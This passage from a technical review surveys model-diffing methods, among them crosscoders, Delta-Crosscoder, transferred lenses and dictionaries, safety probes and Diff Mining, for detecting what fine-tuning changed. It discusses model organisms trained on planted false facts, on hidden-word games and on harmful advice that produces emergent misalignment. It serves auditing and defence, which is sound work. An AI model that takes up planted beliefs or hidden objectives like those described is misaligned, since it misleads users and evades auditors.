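Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of texts and sets the others to zero. The rule puts no direct penalty on vector length, so weak base vectors can remain. It also discourages splitting a shared feature, because both halves would count towards the limited number of activations it keeps. Far fewer of this crosscoder's features were labelled chat-only, and those features showed almost no sign of either problem. To compare sets of equal size, the researchers also took its 3,176 features with the highest r. More of these were genuinely specific to the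 chat model than in the original crosscoder's set.

The chat-specific features included one for false information, one for personal questions and several for refusal, each with its own kind of trigger. They also had a causal effect, narrowing the gap between the base and chat models' predictions. These are the best examples so far of what the view predicts. False statements about chemistry and about football share hardly any words, so a feature that responds to both has no obvious group of tokens to project to.

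### Ten models with a known change

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for crosscoders because it may change only a few features slightly. Reconstructing the activations well depends mostly on common features that both models share, so these take up nearly all of the crosscoder's limited capacity. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to give more weight to small differences between the models.

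They reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. If a is the base activation and b the fine-tuned one, an extra loss term requires these features to predict the difference:

‖(b − a) − (W(fine-tuned) − W(base)) z‖².

Here each W contains one model's decoder vectors, and z contains the activations of the reserved features, with those of the shared features set to zero. Both models also answered general prompts, and each model then processed both sets of answers. The answers reflect the fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated to it, which makes the differences between the models easier to find.

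They tested the method on ten model organisms based on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Two had learned false facts about baking or about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. Six had been trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports and had become harmful more generally, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The last had picked up a liking for cats from training on number sequences that never mention them.

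A method counted as successful if at least one of its features was active on relevant texts and changed the model's behaviour in steering tests. For Delta-Crosscoder, the researchers checked only the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. DSF is an earlier crosscoder that sets aside some features as shared. The numbers after BatchTopK are the limits on active features.

| Organisms | Total | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
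|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liking for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with 200 features but elsewhere gives the total as four. The older methods failed almost entirely on Llama and succeeded on every Qwen and Gemma organism except one with the cat preference. The base model may therefore matter as much as the kind of fine-tuning.

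To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of a Llama model. The method classified every reserved feature as shared, with a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have no differences to misinterpret. A model fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a harder test. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero, but bases it on the method finding something in all ten organisms, which measures how few it missed.

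Some features support this view better than others. The baking feature is most active on texts with words such as "cake", "butter", "oven temperature" and "450", and a word list could describe it well enough. A feature from the emergent misalignment models is active on both risky investment tips and manipulative role-play, and no single token covers both.

Token-based methods also did well on the same kinds of model. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder's results with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which translates activation differences into tokens and lets an AI agent question the model about its guesses. A language model graded how well each method identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, both got full marks on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the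 liking for cats. The comparison is rough because Delta-Crosscoder had no agent to ask follow-up questions, but it gives no sign that token readouts miss much in narrow fine-tuning.

### New or merely rotated

A feature can also look new because fine-tuning has changed the direction that represents it. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods can't currently tell such a feature from one that fine-tuning added, even with BatchTopK. They recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

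The objection is strongest against methods that compare directions across models. If the base and fine-tuned models represent the same concept along different directions, those directions can have a low cosine similarity. Latent scaling has this weakness too, because it searches the base model only for the chat model's vector. If a feature kept the same strength but rotated by 80°, the ratio would be about cos 80°, or 0.17, and the feature would wrongly appear specific to the chat model.

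Crosscoders can partly account for rotation because each feature has a separate vector for each model, and the two vectors can point in different directions. A rotated feature can remain a single feature with two vectors of similar length, which counts as shared. The original penalty gives no incentive to keep the feature together, but BatchTopK does. A crosscoder may still split the feature if the two models use it on somewhat different texts. How far fine-tuning rotates a model's directions has to be measured.

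A dictionary can also gain features because the text changed rather than the model. Barez and colleagues describe a way to control for this. Researchers start with a dictionary for the base model and continue training it in three stages, first on the base model with the fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. Only features that appear at the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

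The most informative check is to steer the base model with the supposedly new direction. Kassem and colleagues asked the unmodified base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and it correctly said no. When they added the feature's direction, it endorsed the false claim. The directions from the abortion and harmful-advice models also produced the trained behaviour in their base models. For harmful advice, the researchers conclude that the direction represents a capability the base model already had but didn't normally use.

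This result counts against the claim that training added these features, but something about them may still be new. The base model's later layers can clearly respond to the vector, but the base model may never produce it on its own. Fine-tuning may have added only the trigger, which would fit the view that fine-tuning redirects existing computations. Strong steering can also work through pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

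The case that a direction is new would be stronger if removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminated the trained behaviour, but adding it to the base model, after correcting for any rotation, didn't produce that behaviour. The direction for liking cats comes closest to meeting this test. Steering the base model with it made the model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats. But on unrelated prompts, the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects in the fine-tuned model too.

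## Does fine-tuning preserve the coordinates?

Researchers can test whether two models share coordinates by building a tool that reads the base model's internal vectors and applying it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. If the tool still works, fine-tuning has preserved whatever that tool depends on. Different tools depend on different things, so the same pair of models can pass one test and fail another. Vocabulary projection depends on the embedding and unembedding matrices, so we start with how much fine-tuning changes them.

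### The embedding and unembedding matrices

Dar and colleagues kept the embedding matrix frozen in their film-review experiment, and LoRA usually leaves it unchanged too. The base and fine-tuned models then have the same embedding matrix, and only the vectors that the layers produce can change. Full fine-tuning normally trains the embedding matrix as well.

In an untied model, the input and output tables receive different updates. Under plain gradient descent, an input vector changes only when its token occurs in the training text. The output vectors all change at every step, because softmax gives every token some probability. Training pulls the correct token's output vector towards the final stream vector and pushes the others away from it, in proportion to their probabilities. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its output vector is only ever pushed away. All such vectors are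 pushed in the same direction, which should make them more alike.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) reports signs of this in Gemma 3, which has tied embeddings. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the tokens that drew closer together during instruction tuning were often HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts. These were plausibly rare in the tuning data, but only Google can check this.

The token tables change in full-scale training. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 291 weight arrays had changed, including both token tables. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of 339 arrays, both small bias vectors, were unchanged.

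Fine-tuning seems to change the embedding tables only slightly. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, picked 20,000 random tokens and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The similarities in each Llama 3 model had a correlation close to 1 with those in its instruction-tuned version. But rotating a whole table wouldn't change these similarities, so this test can't detect a rotation.

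*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared 30 singular vectors of the output matrix before and after instruction tuning. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors kept the same groups of top tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens of several vectors changed from punctuation and brackets to words in Turkish, Korean and English. This comparison may exaggerate the change, because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix after a tiny change to the matrix.

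The most direct test would measure how far fine-tuning moves each token's vector. No such figures seem to have been published for current open models, although anyone could compute them from the public weights. Untied models would need separate figures for the input and output embedding tables, because one could change without the other.

Projections also usually leave out the gains in the normalisation layers. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training only scaled these gains up or down together, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the old and new values. If that holds generally, ignoring changes in the gains has little effect on a word list.

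### The layers in between

Fine-tuning could change how the layers use the stream even when the token tables are identical. In all eight of Wang's pairs, however, each layer's weights kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more with the original weights. The average change ranged from 0.6 per cent of the weights' size in Mistral-7B to 15.6 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B.

The architecture doesn't require the weights to stay so similar. A feed-forward layer computes the same thing if its neurons are shuffled, but when Wang shuffled one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between its weights and the tuned version's fell from about 1 to 0.002. Fine-tuning had therefore left the neurons in their original order.

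However, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) added a random change to the weights of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, as large as the change its post-training had made. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.5 to 11.9 per cent.

A better test is to put parts of one model into the other. Wang changed one layer at a time from its instruction-tuned values to its base values, left the other layers as they were, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. An increase in loss of 0.69 nats means that the model gives the right token about half as much probability. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the loss never rose by more than 0.0062 nats. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose by up to 2.76 nats when the last layer was changed, even though that model's layers also had cosine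 similarities of at least 0.99.

Continued pretraining on a specialised body of text changes much more. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the general Qwen2.5 base models, but their layers had average cosine similarities of about 0.5 to 0.75 with the originals. Moving a single layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model back to its base values raised the loss by more than 0.1 for 27 of the 28 layers, and by up to 9.09 for the first layer. Two models that start from the same weights therefore may not stay compatible.

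Layer swaps may work well partly because a model depends little on any one layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted single layers from Pythia 6.9B and found that only the first one mattered much. A model that can do without a layer can probably also tolerate a slightly mismatched one.

### Reading Vicuna with LLaMA's lens

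Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the logit lens's errors. The remaining layers' additions to the stream don't average to zero, and the directions along which the stream varies most shift from layer to layer. As a result, the lens systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

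The tuned lens corrects for both problems. For each layer, it learns a d-by-d matrix A and a vector b, together called a translator, and computes

logits = LayerNorm(hA + b)U,

where h is the stream vector. Training adjusts A and b until these predictions match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible. It doesn't use the correct answers as targets, so the translator has no incentive to learn things that the model itself doesn't know.

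To test whether a lens still works after fine-tuning, Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, then applied the LLaMA lens to Vicuna. On RedPajama text, the LLaMA lens's predictions diverged from Vicuna's final predictions by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of Vicuna's own lens. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. The LLaMA lens also did much better than the logit lens.

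The transferred lens used Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose fine-tuning had rotated the whole stream by a matrix R, so that h became hR and U became RᵀU. Ignoring normalisation, the transferred lens would compute

(hRA + b)RᵀU = hRARᵀU + bRᵀU.

If A were the identity matrix and b were zero, the rotation would cancel and the lens would work perfectly. Real translators are more complicated, since otherwise the logit lens would have worked just as well. A large rotation should therefore have made the lens somewhat worse. A stricter test would also use LLaMA's unembedding matrix.

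The lens may also miss small shifts. Belrose and colleagues found that a translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The Vicuna experiment is therefore good evidence against a drastic change of coordinates, in agreement with the cross-model patching of Prakash and colleagues, but it provides little evidence for or against rotations of a few degrees.

### Dictionaries trained on the base model

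A sparse autoencoder tests more of the space than a tuned lens does, because it has to reconstruct the whole activation rather than only the part that predicts the next token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of base models and used them on the corresponding chat models.

They replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On their scale, 100 per cent means no damage and 0 per cent means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary scored 98.85 per cent and the chat model's dictionary scored 99.01 per cent.

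These scores make the two dictionaries look more alike than they are. The baseline sets the activations to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic. The base dictionary explained 61 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 per cent for the chat model's own dictionary. Kissane and colleagues also left out the fewer than 1 per cent of activations that were unusually large, mostly at the start of a text or at newlines, because the base dictionary reconstructed them very badly. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens fixed this and made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

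The base dictionary failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, scoring only 25 per cent. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large weight difference between the base and chat versions. Their explanation is plausible, but they had only one failure to explain, and they did not try the extra training on this model.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and separated the effect of the text from that of the model. Switching from web text to conversations with the base model increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Then switching to the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent. So most of the total increase of 7 to 8 per cent would have occurred without fine-tuning.

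A dictionary could transfer well simply because the activations barely changed. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth, for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base dictionary still did reasonably well on these tokens, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two activations. But the two activations used different sets of features. Each uses 100 features, and the reported overlap corresponds to roughly 18 to 67 in common.

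Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the fine-tuned model uses the same features on different occasions. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline for the overlap, because many features rank near the top-100 cut-off and random noise alone would replace some of them.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. Using the base dictionary, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them into an approximate refusal direction. Removing this direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent. When they picked the features by their response in the base model instead, the share only fell to about 70 per cent. Just 5 of the 64 features were in both sets. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the base model has no chat format and they had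 to read its activations at a different token.)

The combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction, so these 64 features leave out about three-quarters of that direction's squared length. The base dictionary still contains enough to control refusal.

### Safety probes on eight successors

Most of these tests covered lighter training than distillation. Tsatsos studied four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two fine-tuned versions, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and an instruction-tuned model from the base model's developer.

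The linear probe uses the stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of a prompt, to predict whether the request is unsafe. Tsatsos trained it on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use similar alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. He tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

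The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to the successors unchanged, with the same scaling of the activations. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and the angles show how far it has turned in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
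|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC hardly changed, and larger rotations didn't predict larger changes. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, the AUC changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The margins of error on XSTest are too wide to rule out a loss of a few hundredths, so the agreement across four model families and two test sets is better evidence than any single figure.

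The rotation isn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned them by similar amounts. Sampling noise doesn't explain the rotation either, since correcting for it changed the cosines by less than 0.03.

An earlier run also included models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The reinforcement learning models had changed too little for a test of whether a probe still works on a changed model.

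### Why a rotation need not break a probe

A linear probe measures only one component of the activation. Suppose the average safe and unsafe prompts in the base model differ by the vector (1, 0), and the probe uses the first coordinate. In the fine-tuned model they differ by (1, 0.7). The safety direction has turned by 35 degrees, but the difference in the first coordinate is still 1, so the probe works as well as before.

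The old probe misses the new difference in the second coordinate, which a probe trained on the successor could use. If the prompts are equally spread out in every direction, the full separation is √(1 + 0.7²) = 1.22, and the old probe keeps 1/1.22 = 0.82 of it, the cosine of 35 degrees. But if the prompts are twice as spread out along the second coordinate, the difference there counts half as much, so the full separation is 1.06 and the old probe keeps 0.94 of it.

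Tsatsos compared the four distilled models with the prediction for equal spread. He converted each AUC into a separation d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, using AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that the successors' own probes achieved, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the rotation alone.

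That pattern would fit the two-coordinate example, in which the probe doesn't measure part of the rotation. The successors' own probes also did better than the base models' probes in all eight cases, as expected if the successors had gained a new difference and kept the old one. But Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four values. For the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was above the prediction in two cases and below it in the other two.

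When AUC is already high, it also falls only slightly as separation decreases. If a successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.93 and a transferred probe keeps 82% of the separation, the transferred probe's AUC is still about 0.89. A direction could therefore turn by 35 degrees and cause the full predicted loss while the probe still appeared to work.

### How much the probes read beyond the words

A probe that detects only alarming words could transfer because both models receive the same words as input. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers that saw only the text of the prompts. The best one used short sequences of characters and had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base-model probes, so their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

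The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, so they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. The successful transfer may therefore show only that the models represent alarming language in similar ways, not that they share a deeper representation of harmfulness.

Tsatsos also projected the safety direction onto the vocabulary, though he does not rely on the results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top tokens on the unsafe side included "anonymous" and "contraception" before distillation, and "anonymous" and "privacy" after it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lists were meaningless word fragments even though the probes worked well, so a direction can evidently survive fine-tuning even if it was never readable as words.

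### What "shared" can mean

Two models share tokens if a vector gives the same word list through either model's tables. This seems likely for most instruction-tuned models, given how little the tables appear to change. One could test it by projecting a large set of vectors through both models' tables and counting the top tokens in common, separately for input and output. Similar angles between tokens aren't enough to show that two models share tokens, because even separately trained models can have similar angles. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the dictionaries of different models have similar layouts after allowing for rotation.

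The two models share a decision boundary if a classifier trained on the base model's activations also sorts the fine-tuned model's activations correctly. The AUC only measures whether the classifier ranks prompts in the right order. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. The ranking was preserved, but the scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. Testing for a shared boundary therefore requires keeping the cut-off fixed and comparing both kinds of error on new prompts.

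Sharing directions is a stricter requirement, because the same vector must represent the same concept in both models. One could test this by measuring the angle between the two models' directions for each of many concepts, and comparing it with the angle between two estimates of the same direction from a single model. One could also check whether a direction from one model has the same effect in the other. Tsatsos's angles suggest that distilled models meet this requirement only roughly.

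Rotation matters most when researchers subtract one model's activations from the other's. If a concept keeps its strength but its direction turns by 35 degrees, the subtraction leaves a vector 60 per cent as long as the original. A 17-degree turn still leaves one 30 per cent as long. A rotated concept could therefore look new in a projected activation difference, as it can in a dictionary comparison.

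## Can training content be recovered from activation and output differences?

Base and fine-tuned models usually share enough of their coordinates for researchers to subtract one model's activations from the other's. If the readability claim is right, the difference should translate into words about the training data. Researchers have tested this on model organisms, whose training data they know, using two methods that return lists of tokens. The Activation Difference Lens compares the models' activations halfway through the network, and Diff Mining compares their token scores at the end.

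### Averaging over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens. (Minder and Dumas also led the crosscoder study of chat tuning.) They take 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning and run both models on each. They record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they subtract one activation from the other and average over the samples:

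δⱼ = mean of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)].

Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text, so δⱼ mainly contains what fine-tuning adds to the stream regardless of the text. If a model handled recipes differently after training but processed everything else as before, its average difference on random web text would be close to zero, and the lens would reveal nothing. The method works only if training also changes how the model processes text on other subjects.

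Minder and colleagues checked positions up to 128. The most informative position varied between models, but later positions were generally less informative than the first few.

### Decoding with Patchscope

They decode each δⱼ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which uses the model's later layers as the decoder. Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscope in 2024.

For Patchscope, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt with three tokens, such as "man", "1135" and "hello", each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. The prompt ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with λδⱼ, where λ sets the strength. The remaining layers process this vector as if the model had computed it. Because the prompt repeats each token, the model tends to predict a token that matches the vector's content.

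Tokens in the prompt can leak into the results, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different tokens and keep only candidates that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. To choose λ, they scale δⱼ to the length of a typical activation and try 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5-mini then picks the multiplier that gives the largest coherent set of tokens. Because this step favours coherent lists, it could make noise look meaningful, although a coherent list about the wrong subject would not help identify the training content.

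These are some of the tokens that Patchscope returned:

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences that instil a liking for cats | Qwen2.5 7B | cat, tiger, kitty |
| Risky financial advice | Qwen2.5 7B | stocks, options, investments |
| False facts about baking cakes | Gemma 3 1B | Culinary, masterful, and the Korean for "art" and "science" |

Patchscope worked better than the logit lens, but its results are weaker evidence for the readability claim. The logit lens reads δⱼ directly through the token tables, while Patchscope first passes it through half of a trained network, whose layers can convert a vector that resembles no token into one that does. A good Patchscope list therefore shows that those layers can turn δⱼ into words, but not that δⱼ already resembles them.

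Minder and colleagues also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δⱼ at every position while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. One prompt asks for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cat model wrote about "cozy cat coffee", and the steered finance model offered to triple the reader's risk. The text embeddings of the steered answers were highly similar to those of the fine-tuning data.

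### Thirty-three models and an agent

The tests covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that assert a false fact, one for each of five facts in each of four models. The facts concerned cake baking, a vote on abortion in Kansas, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, Roman concrete, and a programming comment that tells reviewers to ignore the code below it. Each of these twenty was trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. The other 13 were of the same kinds that Kassem and colleagues used for Delta-Crosscoder: six trained on harmful advice, six that hide a word in a guessing game, and the cat model.

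GPT-5-mini judged which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. It judged each list three times, and a token counted only if it was judged relevant every time. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism. The judge was given the purpose of the training and the most frequent words in the data, so it could look for expected content, as could the people who looked for sentiment words in the film-review experiment.

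A second test avoids this problem. Minder and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent the token lists from both decoders, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. The agent had to identify the training's purpose without any hint about the subject. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The black-box agents received only unsteered answers. A grader given the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher scores required specific claims from the documents.

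| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps. Agents without it did worse even with ten times as many prompts, and the benefit remained when Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The black-box agents did well only on the guessing game, which the models fine-tuned to play it openly describe to users.

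The abstract's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at identifying specific details comes from comparing 30 per cent with 1 per cent. One organism would be 3 per cent of the 33, so the black-box agents had practically no successes to compare with. The agent's own results are more useful. It found the broad purpose of the training for 30 organisms but reached a grade of 4 for only 10. These grades don't separate the contribution of the token lists from that of the steered text, which can reproduce whole phrases in the style of the training data.

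### Looking past chat training

All these organisms started from chat models, so the activation difference reflected only the narrow training. For the five false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, Minder and colleagues also tried a harder comparison, using the original pretrained model as the base. The difference then also included all of the chat training. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly.

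This is encouraging for an auditor who has only the original base model to compare with. But the method is limited, because the lens picks up whatever shifts the stream in the same direction on every text, which may not be the training that most changed the model's behaviour. Chat training had changed the model more broadly, yet the readable part of the difference was about cakes or concrete.

### Counting the tokens whose scores rise

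Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. Minder and Dumas are co-authors, and the tests use the same agent and grading method, so this is not an independent check on the earlier work. For a token v and a text x, Diff Mining computes

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

This is closely related to vocabulary projection. Let h and h′ be the final stream vectors of the base and fine-tuned models after normalisation, and U and U′ their unembedding matrices. The differences for all tokens together are

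h′U′ − hU = (h′ − h)U + h′(U′ − U).

If fine-tuning did not change the unembedding matrix, the second term is zero and Diff Mining projects the activation difference at the last layer. But the method doesn't require the two models to share coordinates, because rotating one model's final residual stream and unembedding matrix together leaves its logits unchanged. A successful result therefore supports the readability claim but not the coordinate claim. The Activation Difference Lens depends on both claims because it subtracts one model's internal activations from the other's.

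The simplest version of Diff Mining counts tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how many lists each token appears in and report the 100 most frequent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a token picked at random would appear in at most 0.1 per cent of the lists on average. Taking the mean or median of the logit differences instead mostly gave noise.

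Log-probabilities give the same counts. In any context, they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, so the ranking of the differences doesn't change. An auditor could therefore use a commercial service that reports probabilities, but many services report them for only the few most likely tokens.

For the model trained on false baking facts, the 20 most frequent tokens included these:

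| Token | Share of contexts |
|---|---|
| Technique | 20.1% |
| professionalism | 17.4% |
| Precision | 12.2% |
| Cocktail | 10.6% |
| Frozen | 9.6% |
| técnico (Spanish for "technical") | 9.0% |
| Revolutionary | 8.9% |

The English words in the top 20 don't include "cake". In a Qwen3 1.7B version of this organism, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. That increase makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to one whose logit stays the same, but "cake" is so unlikely in most web text that the model would still hardly ever write it. The scores can therefore reveal training that ordinary conversation doesn't.

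Many of the top tokens reflect the style of the documents rather than their subject. The training data included syllabuses and workshop brochures from invented culinary institutes, which promise "precision" and "revolutionary" methods for professionals. Only "Frozen" points to a specific false claim in the documents, that butter should be used straight from the freezer.

### Separating several topics

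A single list mixes everything the model has learned. Kocher and colleagues try to separate the topics with non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a table M with one row per context and one column per token, keep the largest positive logit differences in each row and set the rest to zero. They then look for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries and a product close to M (M ≈ WH). Each row of H is a topic, a set of weights on tokens, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context.

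Suppose one context raises "cake" by 3 and "oven" by 2, a second raises them by 6 and 4, and a third raises "code" and "script" by 2 each. Two topics reproduce these increases exactly. One gives "cake" a weight of 3 and "oven" a weight of 2, and the other gives "code" and "script" a weight of 1 each. Simple counting would put all four words in the same list. Separating the topics depends on their rising in different contexts, and the researcher has to choose the number of topics.

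They applied this to a model trained on both the cake and programming-comment documents, and asked for five topics. The first was clearly about baking, with "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking and cooking. The second included "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake" and "Track". The third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which the researchers attribute to the headings in the synthetic documents. The fourth mostly contained lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth contained unrelated words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The method found both subjects, but the last three topics reflected how text looks. An auditor who didn't know what the model was trained on would have to decide which topics reflected the training content.

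### The overfitting objection

The main objection to these results, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that the readable trace may be a form of overfitting that broader training wouldn't produce. Every document in a narrow training set has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss with a constant bias toward that subject, and the trace may be that bias.

To test the idea, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the base model's component:

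h(new) = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

If the trace is a bias toward cake-related text, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the cake documents and better at predicting ordinary text. This happened in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of the training documents also got worse, but predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse too, about as much as when the researchers replaced the component along an arbitrary direction. They suspect that Gemma's activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that inserting any part of the base model's activations harmed its predictions.

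They then trained on fewer documents, which weakened the trace but also made the models learn the false facts less well. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents made the trace much weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to the baseline, and the model's belief in the false facts declined too. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually and belief declined considerably less. When half of the training texts were ordinary web text, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

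So a model can learn a false fact without the lens being able to detect it. An empty token list is therefore poor evidence that training changed nothing. A clear list may reflect how uniform the training data was more than how much the model learned from it.

The simplest version of the objection doesn't explain the cat model. Both methods found the words "cat" and "kitty" even though the training data consisted only of numbers, so the model can't have picked up those words by overfitting to the text. The number sequences may still have shared a hidden regularity that pushed the model in one direction, which would be a less obvious form of overfitting. It's hard to tell from a single model of this type.

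### Diff Mining with diluted data

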